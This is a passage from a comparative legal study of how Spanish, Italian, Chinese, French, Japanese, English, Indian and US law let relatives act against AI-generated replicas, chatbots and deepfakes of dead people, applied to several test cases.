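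### Spain: relatives are paid, but only for indignity

Spain's Organic Law 1/1982 protects honour, privacy and image. Under article 4, the first right to sue for someone who has died belongs to the person or organisation they named for this purpose in their will. If there is none, the spouse, descendants, ascendants and siblings who were alive at the death may sue. If there are no such relatives, the public prosecutor may act.

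The statute's eighty-year limit applies only to the prosecutor and to organisations named in a will, although DLA Piper describes the law as giving eighty years of protection. A daughter can sue for as long as she lives, but a grandchild born after the death cannot sue.

In Spain, unlike in Germany, relatives can recover money for moral harm. Once they prove an unlawful intrusion, the judge presumes that it caused damage and divides the compensation among them according to how badly each was affected. They have four years to sue, starting when they first could have.

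Kanatá explains in *Digital replicas of the dead* that image rights in Spain expire at death, and that relatives can act only when the dead person's dignity or memory is at stake. In 2016 the Supreme Court rejected a claim by the foundation that manages Salvador Dalí's legacy, because his will had not designated it to defend him and its complaint was purely economic. On this view, an advertiser in Spain could use a flawless replica of a dead actor to sell cars as long as the advertisement did not insult him.

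That may be a little too broad, because the Dalí Foundation wanted control of a market. A daughter who says that her father despised advertising, and that appearing in an advertisement demeans him, is making a claim about his memory, and the 2016 ruling does not clearly bar it. She would still have to persuade a judge that a respectful advertisement can demean the person it shows.

A proposed reform would address part of the gap. In January 2026 the Spanish government approved a preliminary draft of a new organic law on honour, privacy and image, and at the start of July 2026 DLA Piper still described it as a draft under consideration. It would classify the use of someone's AI-generated image or voice without consent as an unlawful intrusion, particularly for advertising or similar purposes. It would also let people forbid the use of their image or voice after their death, whether real, simulated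 or manipulated, and name those who may permit or refuse it. Robin Williams made a similar arrangement through a trust. This provision would help people who address the subject in a will, which few people who die young do.

### Italy: whose consent, in what order

Italy's consent rule for portraits resembles Germany's for pictures but has no ten-year limit. Article 96 of the copyright statute, Law 633 of 1941, requires a person's consent before anyone displays, reproduces or sells their portrait. After the person's death, article 93's rules for private letters apply. Consent must then come from the spouse or children; if there are none, from the parents; then from brothers and sisters; and finally from more distant ascendants and descendants.

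DLA Piper concludes that an AI "resurrection" of a dead person's likeness would need these relatives' consent, and that without it they could obtain an injunction and hold the maker liable. Article 10 of the Civil Code supports this because it lets people sue over the misuse of a picture of themselves or of their parents, spouse or children. Italian courts can award damages for moral harm.

The statute exempts portraits of well-known people and portraits with a scientific, educational or cultural purpose, unless publication would harm the honour, reputation or dignity of the person shown. A documentary-maker can therefore use a dead minister's photograph without asking his children, but a user who generates a video of the minister stripping as a joke cannot rely on the minister's fame. Cases in between are less clear, such as a harmless AI-generated clip of a dead comedian. Italian courts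 have tended to read the fame exemption as serving public information, and it is hard to see what the public learns from an invented conversation.

The General Data Protection Regulation, the European Union's privacy law, does not cover the dead, but Italy also goes further than most countries by extending the rights to see, correct and erase personal data to people acting for someone who has died. Spain gives relatives similar but more limited rights unless the dead person excluded them. These rights cover facts about a person as well as their face, so they may matter when an AI system invents a biography.

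### China: article 994 and "AI resurrection"

Cheng (2025), in *The law of digital afterlife*, describes China as having the most advanced technology and industry for replicating the dead. Sellers on Chinese shopping sites will animate a dead relative's photograph for about 20 yuan (less than three US dollars) and add a cloned voice for roughly 100, according to City News Service's *In China, AI brings the dead 'back,' raises questions for the living* (2026). One Nanjing company has made interactive avatars for more than 1,000 families since 2023. Families usually order these recreations themselves, but strangers also make them. In 2024 the father of the singer Qiao Renliang, who died in 2016, protested at AI videos in which his son seemed to greet fans, and the video-maker took them down.

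Under Article 994 of China's Civil Code, the spouse, children and parents of a dead person may sue whoever harms that person's name, likeness, reputation, honour, privacy or remains. If there is no spouse or child and the parents are dead, siblings, grandparents and grandchildren may sue. The article does not require the dead person to have been famous. It also sets no fixed term, so the protection lasts until no qualifying relative is left.

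On 7 September 2026 the Supreme People's Court applied this article to AI in guidance to judges. The full text, 最高人民法院's *最高法发布《关于依法审理涉人工智能纠纷案件的意见》* (2026), has 24 paragraphs, and paragraph 4 lists "AI resurrection of the dead" among the practices that courts should restrain. 人民法院报, the court system's newspaper, reports in *技术不是“免责牌”，人工智能提供者需承担更多社会责任* (2026) that the drafters added this passage because the court's adjudication committee, its highest decision-making body, asked for it. The guidance does not create new law, as the lawyer Zhao points out in *China sets a judicial benchmark for AI disputes*, but judges give such documents considerable weight.

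Under paragraph 4, courts will support close relatives who sue when someone has made or used a digital figure of a dead person without authority and so harmed that person's name, likeness or reputation. Relatives can ask for civil liability, which in Chinese law includes orders to stop and to apologise as well as damages. Newsgd's *China's top court issues guidelines for AI disputes, targeting deepfakes, price discrimination* translates this only as "damages".

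Under the same paragraph, a living person has only to show that someone used or published a recognisable digital figure without consent. For the dead, harm must also result, and the passage does not identify who can give the authority. A separate sentence on cloned voices mentions only the living, so a family objecting to a cloned voice without a face would have to rely on the open-ended "and so on" at the end of the list of protected interests.

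A recent judgment that did not involve AI suggests how a court might read the harm requirement. 张 (2026), in *电商擅用已逝百岁老人肖像推销，五子女获商业使用侵权赔偿*, reports that a biotechnology company promoted goods in its online shop with a photograph of a man surnamed Yao, who had lived past a hundred. His five children sued in the Beijing Internet Court. The judges held that nobody may use a dead person's likeness without permission, and the company could not prove that it had any. They ordered it to apologise on the shop's home page and to pay the children for their distress, economic loss and costs.

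The court treated the unauthorised use itself as the harm, although nobody had mocked Mr Yao and the report does not describe him as famous. If judges treat replicas the same way, paragraph 4 will in effect require consent, at least for commercial use. The case also shows that China differs sharply from Germany on compensation. The children recovered damages for their own distress, which a judicial interpretation of the Supreme People's Court expressly allows relatives to claim when someone harms the dead.

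### The four test cases

The table sets out the main differences.

| Country | Who may act | For how long | Money for a non-commercial wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | Pictures: spouse and children, otherwise parents. Dignity: a person the dead chose, otherwise close relatives | Pictures and commercial value: ten years. Dignity: until memory fades | No |
| Spain | Person named in the will; otherwise spouse, descendants, ascendants and siblings; otherwise the prosecutor | While those relatives live; eighty years for prosecutors and organisations | Yes |
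| Italy | Spouse and children, then parents, then siblings, then more distant relatives | No fixed term | Yes |
| China | Spouse, children and parents; otherwise other close relatives | While those relatives live | Yes |

Suppose that each of the four people had lived in the country in question and that everything had happened there.

The performer's daughter would have a surprisingly weak claim in Germany. Robin Williams died in August 2014, so the ten-year period ended in August 2024, about fourteen months before Sora 2 appeared. She would now have to show degradation or gross falsification, and a clip of her father chatting on a park bench is neither. In Spain her right to sue would last for her lifetime, but she would have much the same difficulty with an affectionate clip. In Italy the maker would have needed the family's consent, and without it would have to argue that Williams's fame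 excused the clip. In China she could sue as his child, and the result would depend on whether the court applied the reasoning in Mr Yao's case even though nobody was selling anything.

The chatbot imitating Drew Crecente's daughter Jennifer had already been removed, so the question was whether anyone owed him anything for it. German law would give him nothing, because Jennifer had been dead for eighteen years, so the picture rule no longer applied, and an order to remove the profile would be pointless. He has a much better claim in Spain, where turning a murdered girl into a character for strangers to chat with is plausibly an attack on her memory. The judge would presume harm, and the four-year limit on Crecente's claim would run until about October 2028. In Italy he could rely on the unauthorised use of her yearbook photograph.

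In China he could rely on her name as well as her picture, which matters because a chatbot may not use a picture. A Chinese court has already held an app operator liable for letting users build AI companions out of a living celebrity's name and picture. In a commentary on the Chinese news site 环球网, the legal scholar Yao Jia argued that reviving dead performers without their families' consent is a similar wrong. However, he would have a stronger claim against the user who made the profile than against Character.AI, because the guidance generally makes an AI provider liable only if it fails to act after notice, and Character.AI removed the profile the same day.

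These laws handle the case of the sexual image best. The woman had been dead for only a month, so in Germany the colleague needed her husband's consent, and the picture is degrading on any view. The husband could obtain an order and file a criminal complaint. Her parents have no say under the picture rule because her husband survived her, but they can still defend her dignity. None of them would receive compensation for what the colleague did to her, which is hard to justify when the wrong is so grave and the order comes after the neighbours have seen the picture.

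Spain, Italy and China would all allow compensation here, and spreading harmful deepfakes has also been a crime in Italy since 2025. Chinese courts can quickly order a stop to ongoing violations of personality rights. A court official explaining the guidance used sexual face-swaps as the example (刘, 2026, *最高法发布首部涉人工智能司法裁判规则文件*). But the Civil Code makes this order available to people defending their own personality rights, so a husband acting for his dead wife would have to argue that he qualifies.

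In these four countries, the bookkeeper's widow has a claim to argue. An invented conviction for embezzlement seriously falsifies an honest man's life, and German relatives can demand an end to such a falsehood without proving fault. Italian law, and to a lesser extent Spanish law, would let her ask the developer to correct or erase what its system produces about him. In China, article 994 expressly covers reputation, but paragraph 7 of the guidance, on false statements that AI generates by itself, requires notice to the provider first and does not mention the dead. Even if a court let her give that notice, it could only help with later answers. Compensation for what the system already told the first neighbour would be difficult to get in all four countries, since most of these claims for money depend on fault and the developer had never heard of her husband.

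### When relatives disagree, or the dead wanted something else

American heirs settle disputes by counting their ownership shares, but relatives who act as guardians of the dead have no shares to count. Under the usual reading of Germany's picture rule, every relative in the relevant group must consent, so one child can block a replica that the widow and the other children want. Spain reaches a similar result by letting any one of the relatives sue. These rules favour whoever objects most strongly, which makes sense if the purpose is to prevent indignity but is frustrating for a family that wants a memorial film.

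In Italy, if relatives with an equal say disagree, a judge decides after hearing the public prosecutor. Under the same article, the dead person's written wishes always prevail. An actor could therefore approve a replica in writing even if the children find it grotesque, or forbid one even if they want the fee. The writing requirement also addresses the problem in the Pelkey sentencing, because relatives' beliefs about what the dead person would have wanted do not bind anyone.

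German law does not require the dead person's wishes to be in writing. Under the 1999 Dietrich judgment, heirs may exploit the commercial value of the dead person's personality only in line with that person's express or presumed wishes. Presumed wishes are open to wide interpretation, and the heirs, who stand to profit, will usually be the ones interpreting them. But the heirs and the close relatives may be different people. If a singer leaves everything to a manager, the manager inherits the commercial value, while the singer's children can still veto the use of the singer's pictures for ten years after the death.

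In Spain, people can name in their will who may bring claims on their behalf after death, and the draft reform would let them also specify what may be forbidden. The person named takes the family's place, so a daughter whose father named a friend cannot bring a claim on his behalf, even if the friend does nothing.

China has the largest market for replicas and the fewest rules for these disputes. Neither article 994 nor the 2026 guidance addresses the dead person's wishes or disagreement among relatives. These gaps are already causing trouble. The education adviser Zhang Xuefeng died on 24 March 2026, and independent developers soon released chatbot personas built from his books, interviews and speeches. *His Name, Their Judgment* (Shi and DiFranzo, 2026) examined 115 social media posts about these personas and found commenters arguing over who could permit them and whether anyone should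 keep him working after death. A company that Zhang had once partly owned said it intended to investigate, but under article 994 only his relatives could bring a claim.

Relatives may also order the replica themselves. City News Service describes an elderly woman who talks on a tablet to a replica of her son, not knowing that he died in a car accident a year earlier. As his mother, she is one of the few relatives entitled to defend him under article 994, with the same standing as any wife or child he left. If she learned the truth and objected, a Chinese court would have to decide whether a replica ordered by part of the family was unauthorised, and neither the article nor the guidance contains a rule for deciding that.

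## The relatives' own injury: France, Japan, England and India

Courts in France, Japan, England and India mostly start from the view that the dead have no rights. A relative can still sue there, but only for their own injury. In the United States, by contrast, heirs own a right in the dead person's likeness, and in Germany and China relatives can protect the dead person's dignity.

In France, a daughter who objects to a replica of her dead father has to show that it injured her, whereas in Germany she has to show that it degrades him. An estranged son could therefore win in Germany but lose in France, and the opposite might be true of an unmarried companion. Each person's claim is also separate, so a stepson can still sue over a memorial video that the widow approved.

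Compensation is easier to justify under this approach, because the victim is alive. The German objection to paying Helmut Kohl's widow, that money cannot satisfy a dead man, does not apply. But if someone dies without family or close friends, nobody suffers an injury and nobody can sue. In Spain the public prosecutor could still defend such a person.

### France: the murdered prefect

French relatives have brought claims like this since 1858. The family of the actress Rachel had her photographed on her deathbed, an artist sold a drawing based on the photographs, and her sister sued. The court had the copies seized out of respect for the family's grief.

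Article 9 of the French Civil Code now protects private life, and judges have used it to develop a right over one's own image. Both rights end at death. The Cour de cassation, France's highest civil court, held in *Éditions X* (1999) that only the person concerned can sue over an invasion of their privacy. It later ruled that the singer Henri Salvador's widow could not sue over his image either, as the law firm CMS explains in *Validation de la commercialisation de compilations de chansons d’Henri Salvador*. A dead performer's heirs keep a moral right to object to the distortion of his recorded performances, but a replica that invents a new performance may not infringe it.

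According to Martin and Lefevre's *Les collectivités face au droit à l'image* (2025), relatives can oppose the use of a dead person's image only if they prove a personal injury. A court may infer that injury from an attack on the dead person's memory or on the respect due to the dead. In *Amendement n° 1042* (2023), the deputy Habert-Dassault proposed a simpler rule requiring the legal heirs' consent for deepfakes of the dead, but the National Assembly rejected it.

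The leading case concerns a real photograph. On 6 February 1998 a gunman murdered Claude Erignac, the prefect of Corsica, in a street in Ajaccio. Six days later *Paris-Match* was on sale with a two-page colour picture of his body. His widow and children asked a Paris judge to seize the magazine and award them 150,000 francs. The judge thought seizure disproportionate and unworkable, and instead ordered the magazine to print a notice that the picture had caused the family considerable distress. The appeal court softened the notice to state only that the family had not consented to the picture and considered it an intrusion into their private life.

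The appeal judges relied on the family's mourning, but the Cour de cassation (2000) upheld the order because the picture offended human dignity. It did not rule on the family's privacy. This is close to the German reasoning, so French law is not based only on the relatives' own injury.

The publisher then complained that France had violated its freedom of expression. The European Court of Human Rights, in *Hachette Filipacchi Associes v. France* (2007), rejected the complaint by five votes to two and focused on the family's grief. The majority treated mourning as part of the private and family life that Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights protects. They gave weight to the family's express objection and the short time since the murder, and noted that a printed notice was the mildest sanction available.

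Judge Loucaides dissented. He thought that the article plainly condemned the murder and that the family's reaction was exaggerated. He warned that without an objective test for hurt feelings, people could block speech merely by saying it had hurt them. This is a problem for claims about replicas, because almost any imitation of a dead person will upset someone who loved them. The French requirement that the content attack the dead person's memory provides part of the test he wanted. It would probably defeat a claim over the clip of Robin Williams chatting on a park bench, however painful his daughter finds it.

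French judges award money in serious cases. In 2009 the magazine *Choc* published a photograph of Ilan Halimi, bound and beaten, that his kidnappers had taken before his death in 2006. The Paris courts made the publisher black out the picture and pay provisional damages to his mother and sisters. The European Court of Human Rights accepted both orders in 2016.

### How grief loses weight with time

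*Éditions Plon v. France* (European Court of Human Rights, 2004) concerned *Le Grand Secret*, a book in which President François Mitterrand's doctor described how the two of them had hidden Mitterrand's cancer from the public. The book went on sale on 17 January 1996, nine days after Mitterrand died, and sold about 40,000 copies before a judge stopped sales the next day at the request of Mitterrand's family. A Paris court later made the ban permanent.

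The Strasbourg judges approved the temporary ban because the book could only have intensified the family's grief so soon after the death. But they held unanimously that France should not have kept the ban in force after 23 October 1996. By then Mitterrand had been dead for nine and a half months, so the public's interest in the history of his presidency weighed more heavily against his family's distress, and the text was already on the internet.

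The family also received 340,000 francs in damages, on a claim they had inherited from Mitterrand and not for their own grief. The Paris appeal court had declared their claim over Mitterrand's own privacy inadmissible, but it awarded the money because the doctor had disclosed medical secrets, and the publisher had signed the contract, while Mitterrand was alive. Nobody can inherit a claim of this kind over a replica made after the death.

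A family that goes to court within weeks of the funeral is therefore in a much better position than Zelda Williams was eleven years after her father's death. But part of the reasoning in *Plon* does not fit fabricated content, because the public may learn more from a president's medical history as time passes, while it has nothing to learn from an invented sexual picture, ever.

False statements are harder to challenge in France. Under the Press Act of 1881, defaming the dead is an offence only if the speaker meant to harm the reputation of the living spouse or heirs. The Cour de cassation (2000) refused to let a dead man's relatives sue instead under the general rule that anyone who causes damage by fault must repair it, because that would have let them bypass the Press Act.

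### Japan: respect and affection for the dead

Japanese courts protect relatives' feelings of respect and affection for the dead. The Tokyo High Court recognised this interest in 1979, in a case about *Rakujitsu Moyu*, a historical novel by Saburo Shiroyama. A passage described the love affairs of a diplomat who had died in 1929, and his nephew, whom he had treated as a son, sued. The court accepted that such a passage could wrong a relative, but reasoned that these feelings are strongest just after a death and fade, while the interest in historical truth grows. Because more than forty years had passed, the nephew had to prove at least that the passage was false and that the injury went beyond what he should have to tolerate, and he failed to do so.

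In 1989 the Osaka District Court awarded damages to the parents of a woman whom the press had described as the first Japanese woman with AIDS. A photo magazine had secretly photographed her memorial portrait during the funeral rites and published it with a claim that she had worked as a prostitute. She was a private person and the injury was recent, so the parents had a much stronger case than the diplomat's nephew. A court that followed this decision would probably also compensate the husband and parents in the sexual-image case, where the colleague took the photograph from a memorial page.

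In Japan, relatives can also go to the police. Article 230 of the Penal Code makes it an offence to defame a dead person by stating a falsehood, punishable by up to three years in prison, and prosecutors need a complaint from a relative or descendant. In November 2025 police arrested the politician Takashi Tachibana after a complaint by the widow of a former member of the Hyogo prefectural assembly. After the man's death, Tachibana had posted that police had been about to arrest the man, which the prefecture's police chief publicly denied. The offence requires the speaker to know that the statement is false, so it can apply to a user who makes up a crime but is unlikely to apply to a company whose model generates the same falsehood. In a civil claim, carelessness can be enough.

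### England: a practical joke from 1897

English law gives heirs no publicity right and does not recognise defamation of the dead. The singer CoCo Lee died in July 2023, and in March 2024 a Chinese video-maker released an AI "tribute" in which she seemed to encourage her fans. Her family said it caused them severe psychological distress. The Hong Kong lawyer Anthony Leung, writing on the legal site Conventus Law, doubts that they would have won in a common-law country, because the video arguably misled nobody and cost the family no money.

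The nearest English claim for distress comes from *Wilkinson v Downton* (1897). As a joke, Downton told his pub landlord's wife that her husband had fractured his legs and sent for help to get home (Blow, *Case Comment*, 2015). The jury awarded Mrs Wilkinson £100 for the severe shock she suffered. Claimants have rarely succeeded with this tort since, according to *Wilkinson v Downton Revisited* (2015).

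The Supreme Court restated it in *Rhodes v OPO*. The pianist James Rhodes had written a memoir that described the sexual abuse he suffered as a child, and his former wife tried to stop publication because she feared it would harm their eleven-year-old son. The UK Supreme Court's *James Rhodes (Appellant) v OPO (by his litigation friend BHM) and another* (2015), a summary of the judgment, sets out three elements:

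- **Conduct.** The defendant must direct words or conduct at the claimant without justification or reasonable excuse.
- **Intention.** The defendant must intend to cause physical harm or severe mental or emotional distress. Recklessness is not enough, although it is enough for the American tort.
- **Consequence.** The claimant must suffer physical harm or a recognised psychiatric illness.

Rhodes won because he had every justification for telling his own story and did not intend to hurt his son. The judges found it hard to imagine liability for words that were not deceptive, threatening or possibly abusive.

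Most people who make replicas of the dead would not be liable under this tort. The fans who sent Zelda Williams videos of her father directed them at her, but they seem to have thought she would like them. The colleague in the sexual-image case posted to a local group, so the husband would have to prove that the colleague aimed the post at him. If the colleague had sent him the picture to torment him, he would have a good claim, provided it made him ill.

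The Protection from Harassment Act 1997 does not require the victim to have become ill, and it covers people who ought to know that they are harassing someone, but it applies only to repeated conduct. A fan who kept sending clips to a daughter after she asked him to stop might be liable, but a thousand fans who each sent her one clip generally would not be.

English judges must also take account of decisions of the European Court of Human Rights, which may in time help relatives. *Hachette Filipacchi* held only that a state may protect a family's grief. In *M.L. v. Slovakia* (2021), however, the court found that Slovakia had violated a mother's right to private life when its courts failed to protect her from tabloid stories about her dead son, a priest. He had a criminal conviction, but the newspapers had added unverified claims. Relatives of a dead person whose conviction was wholly invented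 would seem to deserve at least as much protection, but English law currently gives them almost none.

### Copyright as a substitute

Relatives in England may have a claim if someone used a copyrighted photograph, video or sound recording to make the replica, as the law firm Mishcon de Reya points out in *Deepfakes of the deceased* (2025). Copyright lasts long after death, and the owner does not have to prove distress. But the owner of a photograph is normally the person who took it, so the husband can sue the colleague who copied the picture from his wife's memorial page into an image generator if he took it himself, but only the friend can sue if a friend took it.

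Copyright also protects a photograph but not the face it shows. A user who types a dead comedian's name into a video model may get a recognisable likeness without copying any identifiable picture. Even if the user copied a scene from a film, the studio would probably hold the claim.

The Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988 contains two lesser-known rights that may be more useful. Someone who commissions a photograph for private purposes, such as a wedding portrait, can object to its publication even if the photographer owns the copyright, and this right passes on death. The Act also forbids falsely naming a person as the author of a work until twenty years after their death, and their executors can enforce this ban after they die. The ban may be the nearest English equivalent of the German ruling on the forged Nolde signatures, but it was not designed for software that imitates conversation.

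### India: the High Courts disagree

Indian courts have mostly considered the rights of the dead in disputes over films. After the actor Sushant Singh Rajput died in 2020, his father asked the Delhi High Court to stop a film based on his son's life. The court refused in July 2023, holding that Rajput's rights of privacy, publicity and personality had died with him. The Madras High Court had taken a similar view in 2021, when a niece of the politician Jayalalithaa objected to dramas about her aunt. Shah Bano's daughter asked the Madhya Pradesh High Court to stop *Haq*, a film inspired by Shah Bano's claim for maintenance from her former husband. The court refused in November 2025, holding that privacy and reputation end at death and cannot be inherited like property.

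The Gujarat High Court reached the opposite result in 2010, when it left in place an interim order that a descendant of the Hindu saint Jalaram Bapa had obtained against a film about the saint. The later decisions make the descendant's position hard to defend in general, but all of these cases concerned dramas about real lives, which have a strong claim to free expression, stronger than that of a replica that puts new words in a dead actor's mouth. Indian judges have acted quickly to protect living people, and the law firm DDG describes an immediate order against any unauthorised use of a celebrity's manipulated image.

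India's criminal code, the Bharatiya Nyaya Sanhita, protects relatives' feelings in a way the civil courts have not. An accusation against a dead person can be criminal defamation if it would have harmed that person's reputation in life and the speaker meant to hurt the feelings of the family or other near relatives. The offence carries up to two years in prison. Like the French Press Act, it depends on the speaker's intent towards the living.

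### Why data protection law leaves out the dead

Relatives cannot normally use the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) to correct a chatbot that invents facts about the dead, because it protects only the living. Member states may set their own rules for the dead, and *Nos données après nous* (2025), a study by the French data protection authority (CNIL), shows how much these rules vary. Denmark extends the GDPR's protection for ten years after death. Estonia lets heirs consent to the use of the dead person's data for ten years, or twenty if the person died as a child. Germany and the United Kingdom have no such provision in their data protection statutes.

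Data about a dead person can also be data about a living one. European regulators gave the example of a dead mother whose haemophilia reveals that her son has it too, because of how the gene is inherited. The son can therefore use his own data rights. The same should hold if a chatbot falsely attributes a hereditary illness to a dead parent, but this would not help with most false claims that a dead person committed a crime.

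Article 85 of the French data protection statute lets people leave instructions about what should happen to their data after they die. These can be specific instructions given to a particular company or general ones covering all their data. The government has never issued the decrees needed for a central register of general instructions, so people who write them have to use someone like a notary. If there are no instructions, the heirs can close accounts, object to further processing of the dead person's data or have it updated.

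In Italy, people can send the company that holds their data a written declaration forbidding others to exercise their data rights after their death. The ban cannot prevent others from defending their property rights or their interests in court. These instructions were designed for email and social media accounts, and most people never write any. CNIL suggests that platforms holding people's conversations could offer them a specific way to refuse, and reports the legal scholar Edina Harbinja's proposal for a "do not bot me" right. *Le droit des données mortes-vivantes* (Bony, 2026) proposes extending the GDPR to the dead and creating a single European register of instructions.

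### The chatbot and the false conviction

If Jennifer Crecente and her father had lived in France, he could argue that turning a murdered girl into a character for strangers to chat with was an attack on her memory that injured him personally. The eighteen years since her death would weaken his claim, but less than the passage of time did in *Plon*, because the user who made the profile was not contributing to a public debate. He could make a similar claim in Japan, where the false biography would help him and eighteen years is much less than the forty-four in the diplomat's case. In both countries he could ask for damages even though the profile was already gone.

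In England, Jennifer's father could not use *Wilkinson v Downton* unless the user who made the chatbot had meant to hurt him. Her executors might argue that the chatbot falsely presented her as the author of its messages, since the twenty-year period for that claim had not quite ended when her father found the chatbot in October 2024. They would probably lose, because visitors knew they were talking to software. In India, the civil decisions are against him, and the criminal offence would require proof that the user wanted to hurt her family.

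The bookkeeper's widow would fail under the French Press Act, the Indian code, the Japanese criminal offence and the English tort because nobody made the false statement that hurt her on purpose. In France she might instead use Article 85 to object to the developer's processing of her husband's data, but it is unclear how that right applies to a sentence that a model generates anew for each user. Her best chance of compensation is the Japanese civil claim, because the falsehood is serious, the death is recent and she does not have to prove intent. She would still have to show that the developer was careless, and persuade the court that an answer given to one neighbour could injure her feelings of respect and affection for her husband in the way a published story would.

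## Emotional distress and family privacy claims in the United States

American relatives who own no publicity right may still be able to sue for an injury of their own, as relatives can in France and Japan. They might claim intentional infliction of emotional distress, which means intentionally or recklessly causing severe distress through extreme and outrageous conduct. They might also claim invasion of the family's own privacy, which courts have recognised mainly for photographs of dead bodies. Neither claim requires the dead person to have been famous, so both matter most to people like Drew Crecente, who can expect little from the property statutes.

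### The four elements of the distress claim

Most states have taken the distress tort from section 46 of the Restatement (Second) of Torts, an influential summary of American law that the American Law Institute, an organisation of judges, lawyers and scholars, published in 1965. The Texas Supreme Court adopted section 46 in a 1993 divorce case, *Twyman v. Twyman*, and one of the opinions there lists four elements:

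1. The defendant's conduct was extreme and outrageous.
2. The defendant acted intentionally or recklessly.
3. The conduct caused the claimant emotional distress.
4. The distress was severe.

Many claims fail on the first element, because the conduct has to go beyond anything a civilised community would tolerate. In *Loft v. Fuller* (1981), a Florida appeal court considered a book about an airliner that crashed in 1972. The book recounted stories from crews on later flights who said they had seen the ghost of the airliner's captain, Robert Loft. Loft's widow and two children complained that the book made them the family of a ghost, and that the author had asked another crew member's widow for permission but never approached them. The judges sympathised, but did not think this came close to outrageous conduct.

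The second element rules out claims over most tributes. Under section 46, recklessness means going ahead despite a high probability of severe distress, and people who make affectionate videos rarely expect to cause any. *AI-Generated Deepfake Video Causes Emotional Distress to Family Member* (2026), an OECD entry in an international database of AI incidents, describes an AI video from July 2026 that showed two dead Argentine television presenters, Jorge Guinzburg and Ernestina Pais, in an imaginary reunion. The video distressed Guinzburg's daughter Malena, although its maker had meant it kindly.

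Unlike in England, the claimant does not need to have a psychiatric illness, but ordinary upset is not enough. Texas, where Jennifer Crecente lived, is stricter than the Restatement. Its Supreme Court limits the tort to cases where severe distress was the intended result or the main risk of the conduct, and treats it as a last resort for wrongs that no other tort covers.

### Targets and bystanders

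Section 46 has a separate rule for people distressed by what someone did to another person. If a man beats a father in front of his son, the son can recover for his distress because he is immediate family and was present. An unrelated onlooker can recover only if the distress causes bodily harm, and a daughter who hears about the beating the next day generally cannot recover. The drafters defended this limit as a practical necessity, since the assassination of a president, for example, distresses an almost unlimited number of people.

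The bystander rule assumes a living victim whose injury in turn harms a relative, so it is hard to apply to a replica of a dead man. Because he cannot be injured, his daughter has to show that the maker targeted her, or at least knew she was present.

Eighteen-year-old Nicole Catsouras died in a car crash in California on 31 October 2006. According to her family's complaint, two Highway Patrol employees, Thomas O'Donnell and Aaron Reich, e-mailed nine photographs of her decapitated body to friends and relatives for shock value on Halloween. The pictures reached more than 2,500 websites, and strangers e-mailed them to her father. One sender posed as Nicole and claimed that she was still alive.

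The trial judge dismissed the family's claims, but the California Court of Appeal revived most of them in *Catsouras v. Department of California Highway Patrol* (2010). On the distress claim, the appeal judges agreed with O'Donnell that recklessness would not have been enough, because the family was not present when the two men sent the e-mails. The claim survived because the complaint also alleged that the men had meant to distress the family, and the judges had to assume at that stage that the allegations were true.

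A person who posts a replica to the public is normally addressing strangers, so the relatives are usually neither targets nor bystanders. They can become targets if the post tags or names them, or if an earlier quarrel shows that the user meant to hurt them. Someone who never considered the family is therefore in a better legal position than someone who set out to hurt them, which is a reasonable way to rank blame but leaves the most common kind of harm without a remedy.

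Chatbots are harder to classify because each reply goes to whoever is typing. If Drew Crecente had started a conversation with his daughter's profile, the program would have replied to him in her name, and he would have been present. But a program has no intentions that a court could examine, and the user who set up the profile would not have known he was there.

### Parody and public issues

Even a relative who proves all four elements may lose under the First Amendment. In 1983 the pornographic magazine *Hustler* printed a mock advertisement in which the television preacher Jerry Falwell described a drunken sexual encounter with his mother in an outhouse. The advertisement carried a small-print warning not to take it seriously. A jury rejected Falwell's libel claim because nobody could have taken the story as fact, but awarded him $200,000 for his distress.

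The Supreme Court unanimously reversed that award in *Hustler Magazine v. Falwell* (1988). The justices reasoned that political satire is often meant to wound, and that "outrageous" has no fixed meaning, so jurors could punish speakers whose views or tastes they disliked. A public figure can recover for distress over such a publication only by proving that it contains a false statement of fact and that the publisher knew it was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was.

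Falwell's mother had been dead for several years when the parody appeared, so his case was partly a son's claim over an invented sexual story about his dead mother. Relatives now bring similar complaints about AI content to lawyers. But Falwell was famous himself, and many relatives are not. The Supreme Court has not decided whose fame matters when, for example, a clip mocks a dead president and his unknown daughter sues. The justices wanted to protect satire of public figures, and that protection would be much weaker if a politician's children could sue where he could not.

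Albert Snyder, the claimant in *Snyder v. Phelps* (2011), was a private person. Members of the Westboro Baptist Church, who believed that God was punishing America for tolerating homosexuality, picketed the funeral of his son Matthew, a marine who had died in Iraq, with signs including "Thank God for Dead Soldiers". Snyder saw only the tops of the signs that day and learned what they said from the television news. A jury awarded him $10.9 million, which the trial judge cut to $5 million, but the Supreme Court held by eight votes to one that he was entitled to nothing. The First Amendment protected the picketers because they were speaking on public land about matters of public concern, and a jury's finding of outrageousness could not override that protection.

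The church had also published an online attack on Matthew and his parents. The justices declined to consider it, partly because Albert Snyder had not raised it in his petition, and noted that an internet posting might raise distinct issues. Relatives' lawyers will presumably use that reservation.

These two limits restrict claims in some of the test cases much more than in others. A clip that changes Martin Luther King Jr.'s speech concerns a public figure and, arguably, a public issue. The chatbot that posed as Jennifer Crecente contributed nothing to public discussion, even though her murder had been in the news. Her father runs a charity that campaigns against teenage dating violence, so a defendant might call him a public figure on that subject, but the chatbot's profile was not about his campaign. Speech on purely private matters has weaker constitutional protection, and the sexual picture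 of the woman who died in the road accident concerns an extremely private subject.

*Hustler* also distinguishes deception from mockery. Nobody believes a clip of King robbing a grocery store is real, so it is not a statement of fact. A replica that viewers mistake for a genuine recording may be a false statement of fact, and its maker knows that it is false. Families therefore have a stronger response to a First Amendment defense if they can show that the clip fooled people, not only that it was vile.

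### The family's privacy in photographs of the body

The family privacy claim began with a dispute over real photographs. Vincent Foster, a White House lawyer under President Clinton, was found dead in a park near Washington in 1993, and five government investigations concluded that he had killed himself. Allan Favish, a lawyer who doubted this, requested photographs of the body under the Freedom of Information Act, which gives the public access to federal records. The Act exempts law-enforcement records if releasing them could unjustifiably invade someone's personal privacy.

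In *National Archives and Records Administration v. Favish* (2004), the U.S. Supreme Court unanimously held that Vincent Foster's relatives had a privacy interest of their own in death-scene photographs of him, which Allan Favish had requested under the Freedom of Information Act. Favish had argued that only Foster could have had such an interest. The justices drew on the long tradition of letting families bury and mourn their dead undisturbed, and worried that murderers could otherwise request photographs of their victims. To outweigh the family's interest, Favish needed evidence that would lead a reasonable person to believe that officials might have acted improperly, and he had none.

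The U.S. Department of Justice calls this principle "survivor privacy". *Favish* interprets one statute about government records and gives nobody a right to sue a private person. The justices noted that different considerations would have applied if the family had been defending Foster's reputation.

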